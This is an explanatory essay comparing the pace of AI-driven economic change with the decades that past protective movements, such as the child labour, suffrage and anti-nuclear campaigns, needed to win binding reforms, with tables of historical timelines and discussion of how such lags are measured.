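# The speed of AI-driven change compared with the time protective movements need

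## The two speeds and how they are measured

New machines and new markets have often taken away people's livelihoods, and those people have often organized to win protections such as factory laws, unemployment insurance, and the right to form a union. These protections tended to come decades after the harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses the same problem but leaves less time to respond, because AI systems gain abilities and users over months and years. Whether organized resistance to AI can win binding limits early enough to matter depends on how fast AI-driven change moves compared with the resistance, and that comparison depends a good deal on what one chooses to time.

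The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now", on 13 July 2026. Its signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Global News quotes most of the text in *‘We must act now’ on AI’s economic impacts, says economists*. The signatories count large-scale job losses among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. In the closing sentence, which the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reproduces, they call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders, but not unions or protest movements, to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions".

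In the organizers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas "AI may give us only a few years", and that waiting for certainty "means arriving too late". Korinek is a University of Virginia professor on leave at the AI company Anthropic, where he joined the economic research team in March, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*. His position gives him a close view of the technology, but his employer has a stake in how people see it.

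Reports differ on how many people signed, mostly because they counted on different days. The Washington Examiner reported almost 200 in *Top economists and AI leaders warn of ‘unprecedented transformation’*. The organizers reported more than 200 at launch, and Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, specifies that this many "initially signed". Two days after the launch, Axios put the number near 2,000 in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). A German financial news report, also headed *We Must Act Now* (2026), gives over 2,700 on 21 July in its text but over 2,300 in its summary. The organizers count sixteen Nobel laureates among the first signatories, while Reuters counted fifteen. The number of signatures rose more than tenfold in eight days, but signing takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of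 what any of these people would do.

The statement also doesn't settle whether Korinek is right. The Decoder, in *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, points out that it stays conditional throughout and names no policy measures. The economist John Cochrane mocked it on X for asking policymakers to steer AI before they have any idea what they are doing, and said it was lucky that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and a sceptic about AI's productivity gains, would not have signed the first draft, but he helped revise it. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI will likely displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. Spread evenly, that is about one job in a hundred each year, which is serious but leaves more time than "a few years" suggests.

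### What is moving, and what pushes back

The speed of AI-driven change can be measured in at least three ways: how fast AI systems become more capable, how fast people adopt them, and how fast people delegate to them. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system so that people no longer do it or check each step. A law firm whose junior staff ask a chatbot for a first draft has adopted AI. If the firm lets a system review documents without anyone rereading them, it has delegated the review.

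These can diverge for years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. It notes that AI might match human researchers at equal cost while people keep the work because of slow adoption or regulation. It also notes that AI could rapidly improve itself on narrow research benchmarks without getting much better at the broad range of economically valuable tasks.

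By their calibration, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing power only if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a composite score of model ability) raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been about 9% since coding agents launched. That figure has risen recently, but they stress that both the data and their model are very uncertain.

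A countermovement is an organized effort by people to limit or reshape an economic or technological change that harms or threatens them. It seeks a protective reform, meaning a binding rule, law or agreement that limits the harm. The term comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that markets spread into labour, land and money in the nineteenth century and society responded by protecting itself. He called the spread of markets and the response to it a "double movement". In *The Next Great Transformation*, published in The Ideas Letter, Jeremy Shapiro of the European Council on Foreign Relations applies the idea to AI, which he expects to provoke countermovements that are "sometimes progressive, often illiberal".

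Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the rate of a change matters as well as its direction, because the harm depends on how fast the economy changes compared with how fast people can adjust. He wrote of the English enclosures, which turned common land into private holdings, that "upon this rate, mainly, depended whether the dispossessed could adjust themselves to changed conditions" (quoted in *Polanyi Among the Postliberals*, Law & Liberty).

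A countermovement can form quickly without protecting anyone. Polanyi wrote his book largely to explain fascism, which he traced to the reaction against the self-regulating market. So the date when people get angry, or even win power, is a poor proxy for the date when a protective reform takes hold.

### The four parts of the response lag

The response lag is the time between the start of a harmful change and the date a protective reform takes effect. It has four parts, each slowed by different things.

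People must first notice a harm and attribute it to the right cause. In July 2026, specialists still disagreed about AI's effect on jobs. The Decoder's survey of the evidence found no study showing a significant effect on the labour market as a whole. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Board found that growth in US programming jobs had nearly halved since ChatGPT's launch, leaving roughly 500,000 fewer jobs than expected over three years, though they cautioned against treating that as a count of lost positions. Another group dated the trouble for programmers and writers to early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Shapiro describes a harm that is even harder to notice, in which firms reduce entry-level work in law, accounting and consulting, removing the first steps of a career while total employment holds steady.

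Organizing turns a grievance that many people share into a body that can bargain, strike or campaign. Rapid change may make organizing take longer. In his foreword to Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz argues that fast transformations destroy old safety nets before new ones develop. He gives post-Soviet Russia as a case where rapid reform eroded the ties between people. Organizers rely on those ties, though Stiglitz does not make this connection himself and it only seems a fair inference.

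The legislating stage begins with an organized demand and ends with a signed law or agreement. Opponents respond during this stage. Shapiro notes that firms can threaten to move profits or assets abroad while still selling in the country whose rules they dislike, which makes a government's threat to tax or regulate them less credible.

Enforcing is the time between the signing of a law and the change in conduct. Measurements that end at the vote leave it out. The European Union's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, but its main provisions apply in steps from 2025 onward.

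A government can also skip the early stages. Shapiro writes that Chinese authorities have held back the wide rollout of self-driving vehicles, partly because they feared what it would do to millions of taxi and ride-hail drivers. In his account, the state noticed the problem itself, before most of the harm.

An invented case shows how much the choice of dates matters.

| Year | Event | Part of the lag that ends |
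|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Insurers start replacing claims clerks with software | (the clock starts) |
| 2033 | A survey ties the clerks' lost hours to the software | Noticing, 3 years |
| 2036 | Clerks found a union with members at most large insurers | Organizing, 3 years |
| 2041 | Parliament requires a human decision on every refused claim | Legislating, 5 years |
| 2044 | Inspectors issue the first fines | Enforcing, 3 years |

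By the definition above, the lag is 14 years. A historian of the union who counts from its founding to the statute gets 5 years, and someone who counts from the survey to the statute gets 8. A critic who thinks the clock should start in 2026, when the software first became good enough to do the job, gets 18. All four figures are correctly calculated, but the longest is more than three times the shortest. Published figures for how long a movement "took" are ambiguous in the same way, so comparing a 5-year figure of one kind with an 18-year figure of another would not show which movement was quicker.

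A movement that never won a reform has no end date, so an average of only the successful movements leaves out the longest waits.

The effect of the lag also depends on the pace of the technology. Suppose the software handles 2% of claims in 2030 and its share doubles every two years. It handles 16% when the union forms, about 90% when the law passes, and all claims well before the first fine. If the share doubles every four years instead, it is about 13% when the law passes and 23% at the first fine. A quantity that keeps doubling grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during the lag, where L is the lag and D the doubling time. Over fourteen years, that means seven doublings at the faster pace, or 128-fold growth, and three and a half at the slower, or about 11-fold. Real shares flatten out as they near 100%, so the formula describes only the early part of the climb, when a reform would have the most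 left to protect.

### When the change weakens the response

The clerks' timeline assumes that the software does not affect the strength of the movement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) disputes that assumption. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation, without any AI system ever seizing power. Governments and firms attend to ordinary people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need them: states need their labour, taxes, military service and willing compliance, and firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. If AI removes that need, governments and firms could lose much of their reason to attend to people. The nearest precedent the paper offers is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income, so it depends less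 on its citizens and can heed them less. Resistance would also weaken: a union has less to threaten with when the employer can use machines instead, and a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it exerts any pressure. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people would see all this and coordinate in time, since the firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on shaping policy and opinion. This is an argument about incentives, with rentier states as its main historical support, and it is strongest if AI displaces people in nearly every role at once. But if it holds even in part, delay weakens a countermovement as well as postponing it.

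People who compare the two speeds have reached three conclusions. Some expect resistance to come too late. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may outpace the institutions that would regulate it, and Korinek gives a similar warning. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology". Cunningham and colleagues also accept that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially, even if the technical conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration were in place. A third group thinks resistance is itself getting faster. They can cite the opposition to data centres, since by 14 July 2026 Guggenheim was describing the push for a moratorium as "going mainstream" in the Democratic Party.

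## Case histories of how long reform movements took

The six movements in the table below all eventually won, and took between 16 and 72 years to get from their start to a decisive law or ruling. These times give a baseline for judging whether resistance is getting faster. Only the campaign against child labour closely fits Polanyi's idea of a countermovement, since the others fought slavery, exclusion from the vote or discrimination. But all six had to notice a wrong, organize, win a rule and get it enforced.

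| Movement | Start | First partial win | Decisive law or ruling | Years to partial win | Years to decisive win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British abolition of slavery | 1787, abolition society founded in London | 1807, ban on the slave trade | 1833, Slavery Abolition Act | 20 | 46 |
| US women's suffrage | 1848, Seneca Falls convention | 1869, vote in Wyoming Territory | 1920, Nineteenth Amendment | 21 | 72 |
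| US child labour | 1904, National Child Labor Committee | 1916, Keating-Owen Act (void from 1918) | 1938, Fair Labor Standards Act | 12 | 34 |
| US civil rights | 1909, National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) | 1915, Supreme Court ruling against "grandfather clauses" in voting law | 1964, Civil Rights Act | 6 | 55 |
| US disability rights | 1974, American Coalition of Citizens with Disabilities | 1977, rules against discrimination in federally funded programmes | 1990, Americans with Disabilities Act | 3 | 16 |
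| US same-sex marriage | 1993, Hawaii court ruling | 2000, civil unions in Vermont | 2015, *Obergefell v. Hodges* | 7 | 22 |

On average, the first partial win came between 11 and 12 years after the start, and the decisive win came after about 41 years. An early win was a poor predictor of when the rest would follow. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, but slavery stayed legal in most of its colonies for another 26 years, and the 1833 Act then forced most of the people it freed to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Early wins also tend to come where they require the least change. Sentience Institute, a research group that studies past movements for lessons for animal advocates, found that campaigns against slavery and the death penalty won their first laws in places where the practice was not in regular use.

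The start dates are the most debatable figures in the table. It counts women's suffrage from Seneca Falls, a two-day convention, but American suffragists had no national organization until 1869. Counting the civil rights movement from the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, rather than from the founding of the NAACP, shortens the time to the Civil Rights Act from 55 years to nine. For same-sex marriage, the table starts with the Hawaii ruling that first gave couples a serious chance in court. But a Minnesota couple applied for a marriage licence in 1970, which would make the time 45 years, and Freedom to Marry, the organization that led the final push, was founded only in 2003, which would make it 12.

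### The child labour campaign, step by step

In the United States, Connecticut passed a law in 1813 that required factories to have their child workers taught reading, writing and arithmetic (Schuman, *History of child labor in the United States*, 2017). A trade union convention called for a minimum age in factories in 1836, and Massachusetts limited children under 12 to ten hours a day in 1842. By the end of the 1840s every New England state had some child labour law, but these laws changed little. Many let parents consent to exceptions or allowed extra hours if the child "volunteered", and few children had papers to prove their age. Reform came sooner in England, where Economic Historian's *Child Labor Law in the United States* (2021) dates the start of the movement to about 1800 and the first significant reforms to 1833.

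Most Americans took decades to see child labour as a problem. Schuman credits the 1870 census with the first widespread recognition of it, while National Archives' *Keating-Owen Child Labor Act (1916)* credits the 1900 census, which counted about two million working children, with prompting a national movement. In 1874, a fire at the Granite Mill in Fall River, Massachusetts, killed at least 20 people, most of them girls and some as young as five. Newspapers across the country covered it, but editorial writers mostly called for better fire safety and ignored why so many children were in the mill.

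Reformers founded the National Child Labor Committee in 1904. Its model bill set a minimum age of 14 in manufacturing and 16 in mining, capped the working day at eight hours and banned night work. The committee began with the states and made slow progress. A 1905 North Carolina bill to raise the age limit from 12 to 14 for girls and for children who could not read looked likely to pass, but it received no votes after the cotton mills organized against it. By 1912 every state had a child labour law, but only four had put the committee's 1904 outline into effect. About 18% of children aged 10 to 15 worked in 1910, the same share as in 1890.

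Competition between states partly explains why child labour reform took so long. A state that banned child labour alone put its own manufacturers at a disadvantage, as Senator Albert Beveridge argued when he introduced a federal bill in 1906. Ohio had barred boys under 16 from its glass industry, while neighbouring West Virginia and Pennsylvania had not. Enforcement was also weak. Schuman quotes the journalist Alfred Hodder's complaint that "the laws once passed, public opinion demands their violation". Maine had a single factory inspector in 1910, and federal investigators found employers openly breaking age limits in every state they visited.

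Beveridge's bill failed, partly because President Theodore Roosevelt doubted that Congress had the power to pass it. A later bill passed the House by 233 votes to 43 but failed in the Senate after one senator raised a procedural objection. In 1916 the House passed a version by 343 to 46 and the Senate by 52 to 12. President Woodrow Wilson had long thought such a law unconstitutional, but he was running for re-election, and an adviser from the committee warned him that the Republicans would support the bill. On 1 September he signed the Keating-Owen Act, which banned goods made with child labour from trade between states.

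The act gave employers a year to prepare, so it took effect in September 1917. The Supreme Court struck it down on 3 June 1918, so the first national limit on child labour lasted nine months. Mill owners immediately raised children's hours from 8 a day to as many as 11 and put them back on night shifts, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2019).

Congress tried again in 1919 with a 10% tax on businesses that employed children, and the Court struck it down in 1922. In 1924 both houses approved a constitutional amendment and sent it to the states, according to DocsTeach's *Keating-Owen Child Labor Act*. Opponents attacked it as a threat to states' rights and a communist plot, and too few states ratified it. Because Congress set no deadline, the amendment is still pending.

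The Great Depression ended the deadlock. President Franklin Roosevelt first used the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 to introduce industry codes that restricted child labour, but the Court struck down that law too, in 1935. Two years later the Court began to accept much wider federal power over the economy. In 1938 Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set a minimum wage, limited the working week and restricted child labour. Roosevelt had included the child labour rules partly because they made the bill harder to vote against. The Court upheld the act in 1941 and overturned its 1918 decision.

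The committee needed 12 years to win its first federal law and another 22 to replace it. During those 22 years, nearly two-thirds of the campaign, reformers already had a large majority in Congress on record but lacked a law that the courts would uphold. A larger membership or better publicity might have shortened the first 12 years, but it is harder to see how either would have shortened the next 22, except by getting the amendment through more state legislatures.

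The 1938 law also covered less than its reputation suggests. It left out farms, bowling alleys and delivery work, and by Schuman's account it applied to only about 6% of the 850,000 children then working. The 1916 law had reached an estimated 150,000 out of two million, or 7.5%. Child labour had meanwhile been falling because parents could afford to keep children in school, immigrants took the unskilled jobs, and newer machines often needed skills that children lacked. The reform therefore took effect after much of the harm had ended. States and the federal government then relaxed the rules during the Second World War, and the number of workers under 18 rose from one million to nearly three million by 1944.

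### Bridgespan's average of 25 years

*Betting on the Tortoise* (Foster, Solomon and colleagues, 2024) examined ten major national policy advances in the United States over the past century, both progressive and conservative. It found that each took, on average, about 25 years of structured work and at least 40 smaller wins. The study comes from the Bridgespan Group, which advises philanthropists and charities, and its web summary gives the time as 25 to 30 years.

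The campaign for same-sex marriage had 88 smaller victories and at least 23 major setbacks, by one count. Supporters lost 30 statewide ballot measures in a row before they won any. They then won in legislatures and courts, and same-sex couples could marry in 37 states by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

The clock in this study starts when someone creates a "movement intermediary", an organization that plans and coordinates a national campaign, and it stops at a significant federal victory. The ten waits differ widely:

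| Policy advance | Years counted | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing reform | 2007–2018 | 11 |
| Same-sex marriage | 2003–2015 | 12 |
| Disability rights | 1974–1990 | 16 |
| Abortion legalization | 1955–1973 | 18 |
| Social Security | 1930–1950 | 20 |
| Environmental protection | 1951–1972 | 21 |
| Women's suffrage | 1890–1920 | 30 |
| Gun rights | 1977–2008 | 31 |
| Abortion restriction | 1974–2022 | 48 |
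| Marijuana legalization | 1970–2022 | 52 |

The median wait is 20.5 years, and the mean is higher, at 25.9, because the two longest waits raise it. Even in the shortest wait, 11 years, a technology whose use doubled every two years would grow about 45-fold, if it had that much room left to grow.

Several of these waits depend on debatable dates. Starting suffrage in 1848 instead of 1890 adds 42 years to that case and raises the mean to about 30 years. The study starts sentencing reform in 2007, but it describes a movement emerging in the late 1990s, and Bridgespan's companion timeline, *Setbacks and Progress* (2024), shows reform efforts picking up in the early 2000s. The Social Security entry ends with amendments in 1950, although Congress passed the original act in 1935. The marijuana entry ends with presidential support for decriminalization, which isn't a law. Dropping that entry would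 cut the mean to 23 years.

The list also counts as wins both the legalization of abortion in 1973 and the ruling that let states ban it again 49 years later. Few of the ten are protective reforms of the kind relevant to AI. Social Security and environmental protection are the closest.

Foster and colleagues give no rule for choosing the ten. They wrote the article to persuade donors to fund patient, step-by-step campaigns, and Solomon had been national campaign director of Freedom to Marry. This doesn't make the dates wrong, but they picked advances that had already happened, so the average leaves out any campaign that spent 40 years without success. The selection could also make the average too long, since reforms won within a few years would have been poor examples of patience.

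### Movements without an end date

Academic research has a similar bias. In *Protest and Opportunities*, a book on the political effects of social movements, Kolb observes that scholars mostly study strong or successful movements and very rarely study failed ones in depth. Studies of the movement against nuclear power, for example, cover France, Germany and the United States far more often than Belgium, Canada or Japan, where protest was weak. Kolb lists the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have added a ban on sex discrimination to the US Constitution, among the prominent failures.

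Supporters first brought the Equal Rights Amendment to Congress in 1923. Congress passed it in 1972 and gave the states seven years to ratify it, then extended the deadline to 1982. Only 35 of the necessary 38 states ratified in time. Three more did so between 2017 and 2020, but the Archivist of the United States has declined to publish the amendment as part of the Constitution because the deadline had passed. People disagree about whether the campaign failed after 59 years, is still unfinished after more than a century, or has succeeded without the government recognizing it.

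How long Chartism, the mass movement of British workers for the vote, took to succeed depends on whether one counts later reforms, since the movement itself failed within about ten years but most of its demands were law within eighty. The People's Charter of 1838 made six demands, including a vote for every adult man, a secret ballot and pay for members of Parliament. Its supporters collected well over a million signatures for a petition in 1839 and about three million for another in 1842. The Commons rejected both by large majorities, and the movement faded after a third petition failed in 1848. Parliament later granted five of the six demands, including the secret ballot in 1872 and pay for members in 1911. It gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, when few of the people who had signed the 1839 petition were still alive.

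Averaging only the movements that won understates how long reform takes, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten movements begin in the same year. Five win, after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, and the other five are still campaigning after 40. The winners took 20 years on average. If the other five all won now, the average for all ten would be 30 years, and it will be higher if they take longer. Bridgespan's figure, like the 20-year average here, covers only movements that won, so using it to predict how long a new movement will take assumes that the movement will win.

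Kolb points out that parties, interest groups, the media and public opinion also shape the outcome, so a movement is not always responsible for a long wait. The child labour committee's campaign took 34 years, and it might have taken much longer without the Depression and the Supreme Court's change of mind, neither of which the committee caused.

### Whether reforms have become faster

In both tables, the two campaigns that started last had the shortest waits. Same-sex marriage is the usual example of a quick reform, and the Yale law professor William Eskridge calls its victory "swift". In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld finds that attitudes towards it changed unusually fast, given that most Americans' core political views stay stable through adulthood.

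The rise in approval of gay marriage looks less unusual, however, when compared with the rise for interracial marriage. Mother Jones' *Chart of the Day* (2014), which uses Gallup polls, found that white Americans' approval of interracial marriage rose 28 points between 1978 and 1997, or about 1.5 points a year. Approval of gay marriage rose 27 points between 1996 and 2013, or about 1.6 points a year. The timing of reform also doesn't always depend on public opinion. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans on interracial marriage in 1967, eleven years before the rise measured in these polls began.

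State laws follow a pattern that can make a slow reform look fast. History News Network's *This Is How Fast America Changes Its Mind*, which reproduces a 2015 Bloomberg comparison of six US issues, describes a few pioneer states, then a trigger such as a court decision, then a rush of other states that ends in a change of federal law. Of the 36 states it counts as allowing same-sex marriage before the 2015 ruling, 28 had joined since 2013. The change appears to have taken two years if measured from 2013, but two decades led up to it.

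Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, argued that state officials decide largely by analogy. They look for a state that has already tried a policy, and its experience eases their fears about what might go wrong. Once many states have a law, officials elsewhere find even weak demands for it hard to resist. When New York banned discrimination in employment in 1945, the governor of New Jersey wrote that he would have liked more time to study the question, but that politically he could no longer wait. Looking to other states can also hold reform back, because legislators worry that regulation will drive business to their neighbours, as they did over child labour.

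States have copied one another's policies faster since 2000 than in the preceding decades, but party alignment has become the best predictor of which states copy which. That should help a movement win quickly in the states its allies control. It helps much less with a national rule, which usually needs votes or judges from the other side. The speed of copying is also hard to measure. Many studies just sort policies into fast and slow or rely on a few chosen cases, a weakness that Mallinson's *Building a Better Speed Trap* tries to correct. Faster copying doesn't mean that movements win more often, either. Mass campaigns appear to have become less successful since the 1990s, according to figures that *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) discusses with some caution.

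Bridgespan's ten cases show no steady acceleration. The four that started between 1890 and 1955 took 22 years on average, the four that started in the 1970s took 37, and the two that started after 2000 took 11 and 12. The last two figures are weak evidence of faster reform because the study came out in 2024. A campaign founded in 2003 could appear in it only by winning within 21 years, and slower campaigns of the same age are still going. A fair test would take every movement that began in a given decade, including those that failed, and measure what share had won after 20 years. None of these comparisons does that, so they cannot show that reform in general has become faster.

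### Which old obstacles have gone

Earlier reform movements in Britain and the United States were slowed partly because many of the people who wanted change could not vote, an obstacle that has largely disappeared. Well under a tenth of British adults could vote before Parliament widened the franchise somewhat in 1832, and the House of Commons elected under the new rules voted to abolish slavery a year later. In most American states, women campaigning for suffrage could not vote against legislators who opposed it. Until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, officials across the American South kept most Black citizens from registering, so the people with the strongest reason to vote for civil rights often could not do so.

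Repression was also harsher. Britain banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824, and after an armed rising at Newport in 1839 the government transported three Chartist leaders to Australia. During a 1912 strike in Lawrence, Massachusetts, police attacked children as they tried to board a train out of town. The attack backfired, leading to hearings in Congress where Camella Teoli, a 14-year-old mill worker, described how a machine had torn off part of her scalp.

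News and organizers also travelled slowly. Chartists carried their petitions from town to town for signatures, and the child labour committee relied on magazine articles and Lewis Hine's photographs to show people what went on inside the mills. A video can now show the public such conditions in an afternoon.

Wider voting rights, less repression and faster communication mostly shorten the early parts of the response lag, when people notice a harm and organize against it. They help less against hostile courts, employers who threaten to move, or the requirement that three-quarters of the states ratify a constitutional amendment. The same-sex marriage campaign had universal suffrage, national television and, for most of its course, the internet. It still took 22 years after the Hawaii ruling to win, and opponents used some of the same tools to defeat it in 30 consecutive statewide votes.

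## How soon new technologies met organized opposition

Most figures for how long a movement took start from the founding of a campaign, so they leave out the years people lived with the problem before the campaign began. For a new technology, the length of this earlier period can differ greatly depending on whether one counts from the technology's first appearance or from its wide use. William Lee built the first knitting frame, a machine for making stockings, in 1589. The Luddites began smashing frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, 222 years later but only about 60 years after frames became common.

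| Technology | Introduced | In wide use | First organized opposition | Years from introduction | Years from wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knitting frames, England | 1589, first frame | about 1750, some 14,000 frames | 1811, Luddites | 222 | about 61 |
| Smallpox vaccination, England | 1798, Edward Jenner publishes his method | 1840, free to the poor | 1853, opponents of compulsion organize in London | 55 | 13 |
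| Cars, United States | 1896, first cars built in series for sale | 1913, a million registered | 1923, Cincinnati petition for speed limiters | 27 | 10 |
| Nuclear power, United States | 1957, Shippingport plant | about 1974, some 50 reactors | 1956, unions challenge a reactor near Detroit | 1 before | about 18 before |
| Genetically modified crops, United States | 1994, Flavr Savr tomato | 1999, over half of soybeans | 1992, Pure Food Campaign | 2 before | 7 before |
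| Facial recognition, United States | 2001, police scan crowds in Tampa | 2016, half of adults in searchable police networks | 2001, protests in Tampa | 0 | 15 before |

Many of these dates could be earlier or later. London knitters broke frames as early as 1710, in a dispute over masters who took on too many apprentices. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars in 1900, when almost nobody there owned one. The Tampa protests were far smaller than the national campaign against police use of facial recognition that began in 2018.

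Most of the Nottinghamshire Luddites worked knitting frames for a living and had no general objection to them. They objected to hosiers who hired untrained workers to knit cloth on wide frames, cut it up and sew it into cheap stockings that soon fell apart. This practice spread mostly after 1800, so the opposition came about a decade after the harm, although the machine was more than two centuries old. The knitters already had trade clubs, and the frames stood in village workshops where people could reach them at night. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the trade.

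Compulsion triggered organized opposition to vaccination. Some doctors and clergymen attacked vaccination from the start, but people who disliked it could refuse it until 1853, when Parliament required parents to have their infants vaccinated. Opponents organized that year, and formed a stronger league in 1867 when Parliament tightened the penalties. They won an exemption for conscientious objectors in 1898, 45 years after compulsion began, although they were wrong about the main medical question.

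The sociologist Allan Mazur found a similar reaction to compulsion when American towns began adding fluoride to drinking water. His *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (2001) reports that protests began almost immediately after federal health officials recommended fluoridation nationally in 1950, and that towns usually rejected it when they voted on it. Opponents called it mass medication. Several countries instead put fluoride in table salt, which people can choose not to buy, and this seems to have provoked less dissent.

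The harm from cars was easy to see. They killed about 18,000 Americans in 1923, many of them pedestrians. That year about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device on every car limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. By then the country had about 15 million motor vehicles, and owners would have had to pay for the device.

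Facial recognition is much harder to notice, because people seldom know when a camera has matched their face. It met early opposition largely because civil liberties groups already existed and were watching for it, but that opposition didn't bring early regulation. Tampa's police began using the technology in 2001 and dropped it in 2003, after it had failed to produce an arrest. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union published records of Amazon selling facial recognition to police forces. In May 2019, 18 years after Tampa's police started using it, San Francisco became the first American city to ban it for city agencies.

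### Loss, distrust and the choice of cases

Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of innovation, studied some 600 years of such disputes. In his view, people oppose a technology because they expect to lose income, identity, a worldview or power, not because it is new. He told Spooner, in *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, that opposition grows when people expect the benefits to go to a few and the risks to many, or the harm to come before the benefits. More evidence of safety may then increase opposition if it doesn't address the loss people expect. Juma's explanation fits the stocking knitters well, but it fits vaccination less well unless a parent's loss of say over a child counts as such a loss.

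Wider politics also affect the timing. Mazur found that campaigning against fluoridation peaked in the early 1950s, in 1964 and around 1970, when Americans were worried about communism or, later, pollution. The arguments against fluoridation hardly changed over those years. A technology introduced during a period of such worry could meet organized opposition years sooner than if it were introduced in a quiet period.

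Six selected cases can't establish a trend, though the last three rows of the table seem to show opposition arriving earlier, and generative AI also met lawsuits and a strike within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops may have met opposition sooner because they had unusually frightening associations and because campaigners had permanent organizations by then. It is also easy to look back from any protest and find a "trigger" a few years earlier.

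A more basic problem is that the six technologies in the table were chosen because they met opposition. The electric can opener, which Bennett Moses (2007) gives in *Recurring Dilemmas* as an invention that required no change in the law, doesn't seem to have provoked a movement either. The cases in Juma (2016), *Innovation and Its Enemies*, which include coffee, margarine, recorded music and farm machinery, are also all controversies. For his later book, *True Warnings and False Alarms* (Resources), Mazur took 31 disputes from a list that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled. But Lawless's list was also made up of public controversies, so even this sample cannot show what share of new technologies people resist.

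### Nuclear power

In August 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, approved an experimental reactor called Fermi 1 on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers had doubts about the design. The United Auto Workers and two other unions challenged the permit that same month. They won in the appeals court in 1960 and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, without causing known injuries outside the plant. The unions could act this early because they already had lawyers, money and many members near the site.

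The first clear victory came in California. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric planned a reactor at Bodega Head, close to the San Andreas fault, and local opponents formed an association to oppose it in 1962. They released 1,500 balloons from the site to show where radioactive material might drift. The company dropped the plan in 1964, after federal staff questioned whether the plant could survive an earthquake.

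The balloons drew on an existing fear. In the 1950s a mass movement had opposed atmospheric nuclear weapons tests, partly because the fallout contaminated milk. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, writes that this movement ended abruptly with the 1963 test-ban agreement and that many activists turned to the Vietnam War. Concern about low-level radiation returned in the late 1960s with protests against power plants. So opponents of nuclear power did not have to persuade the public from scratch that small doses of radiation might be dangerous.

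Utilities were ordering reactors in large numbers by then, and each one needed a site, a licence and public hearings, which gave opponents chances to intervene. In 1971, in a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh environmental damage properly before issuing licences. Licensing slowed sharply for more than a year while the commission rewrote its procedures. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave reactor regulation to a separate agency. In 1976, 20 years after the unions' first challenge, California banned new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste.

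In West Germany, farmers and wine growers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in February 1975, and the utility never built it. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and their parliament then banned nuclear power. Protests elsewhere were less successful. Police arrested 1,414 people during a site occupation at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977, but one of the two planned reactors began commercial operation in 1990. France adopted a huge reactor-building programme in 1974 and completed most of it despite large protests, helped by a state-owned utility and a licensing system that gave opponents few chances to intervene.

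It is hard to say how much the movement achieved in the United States, because utilities had other reasons to cancel reactors. They eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973, but growth in electricity demand had slowed, interest rates had risen and construction costs had soared. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then made the public and regulators more cautious. Protest and litigation added to the delays, which were expensive for companies that had borrowed billions. Most of the plants already running stayed open. Germany did close its plants, under a phase-out law passed in 2002. Later governments weakened the law, then sped up the phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The last three plants shut in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

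### Genetically modified crops

Opposition to genetic engineering began before any modified crops were on sale. Scientists themselves paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and in 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued to stop a field test of modified bacteria meant to protect plants from frost. He started the Pure Food Campaign in 1992, after US regulators decided that most modified foods needed no special approval or label. The Flavr Savr tomato, altered to soften more slowly, went on sale in 1994.

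American farmers began planting genetically modified soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996. Modified varieties made up 17% of the US soybean crop in 1997 and 68% in 2001. The beans tolerated a common weedkiller, which saved farmers work. Processors mixed them with ordinary beans, and most shoppers could not tell which foods contained them.

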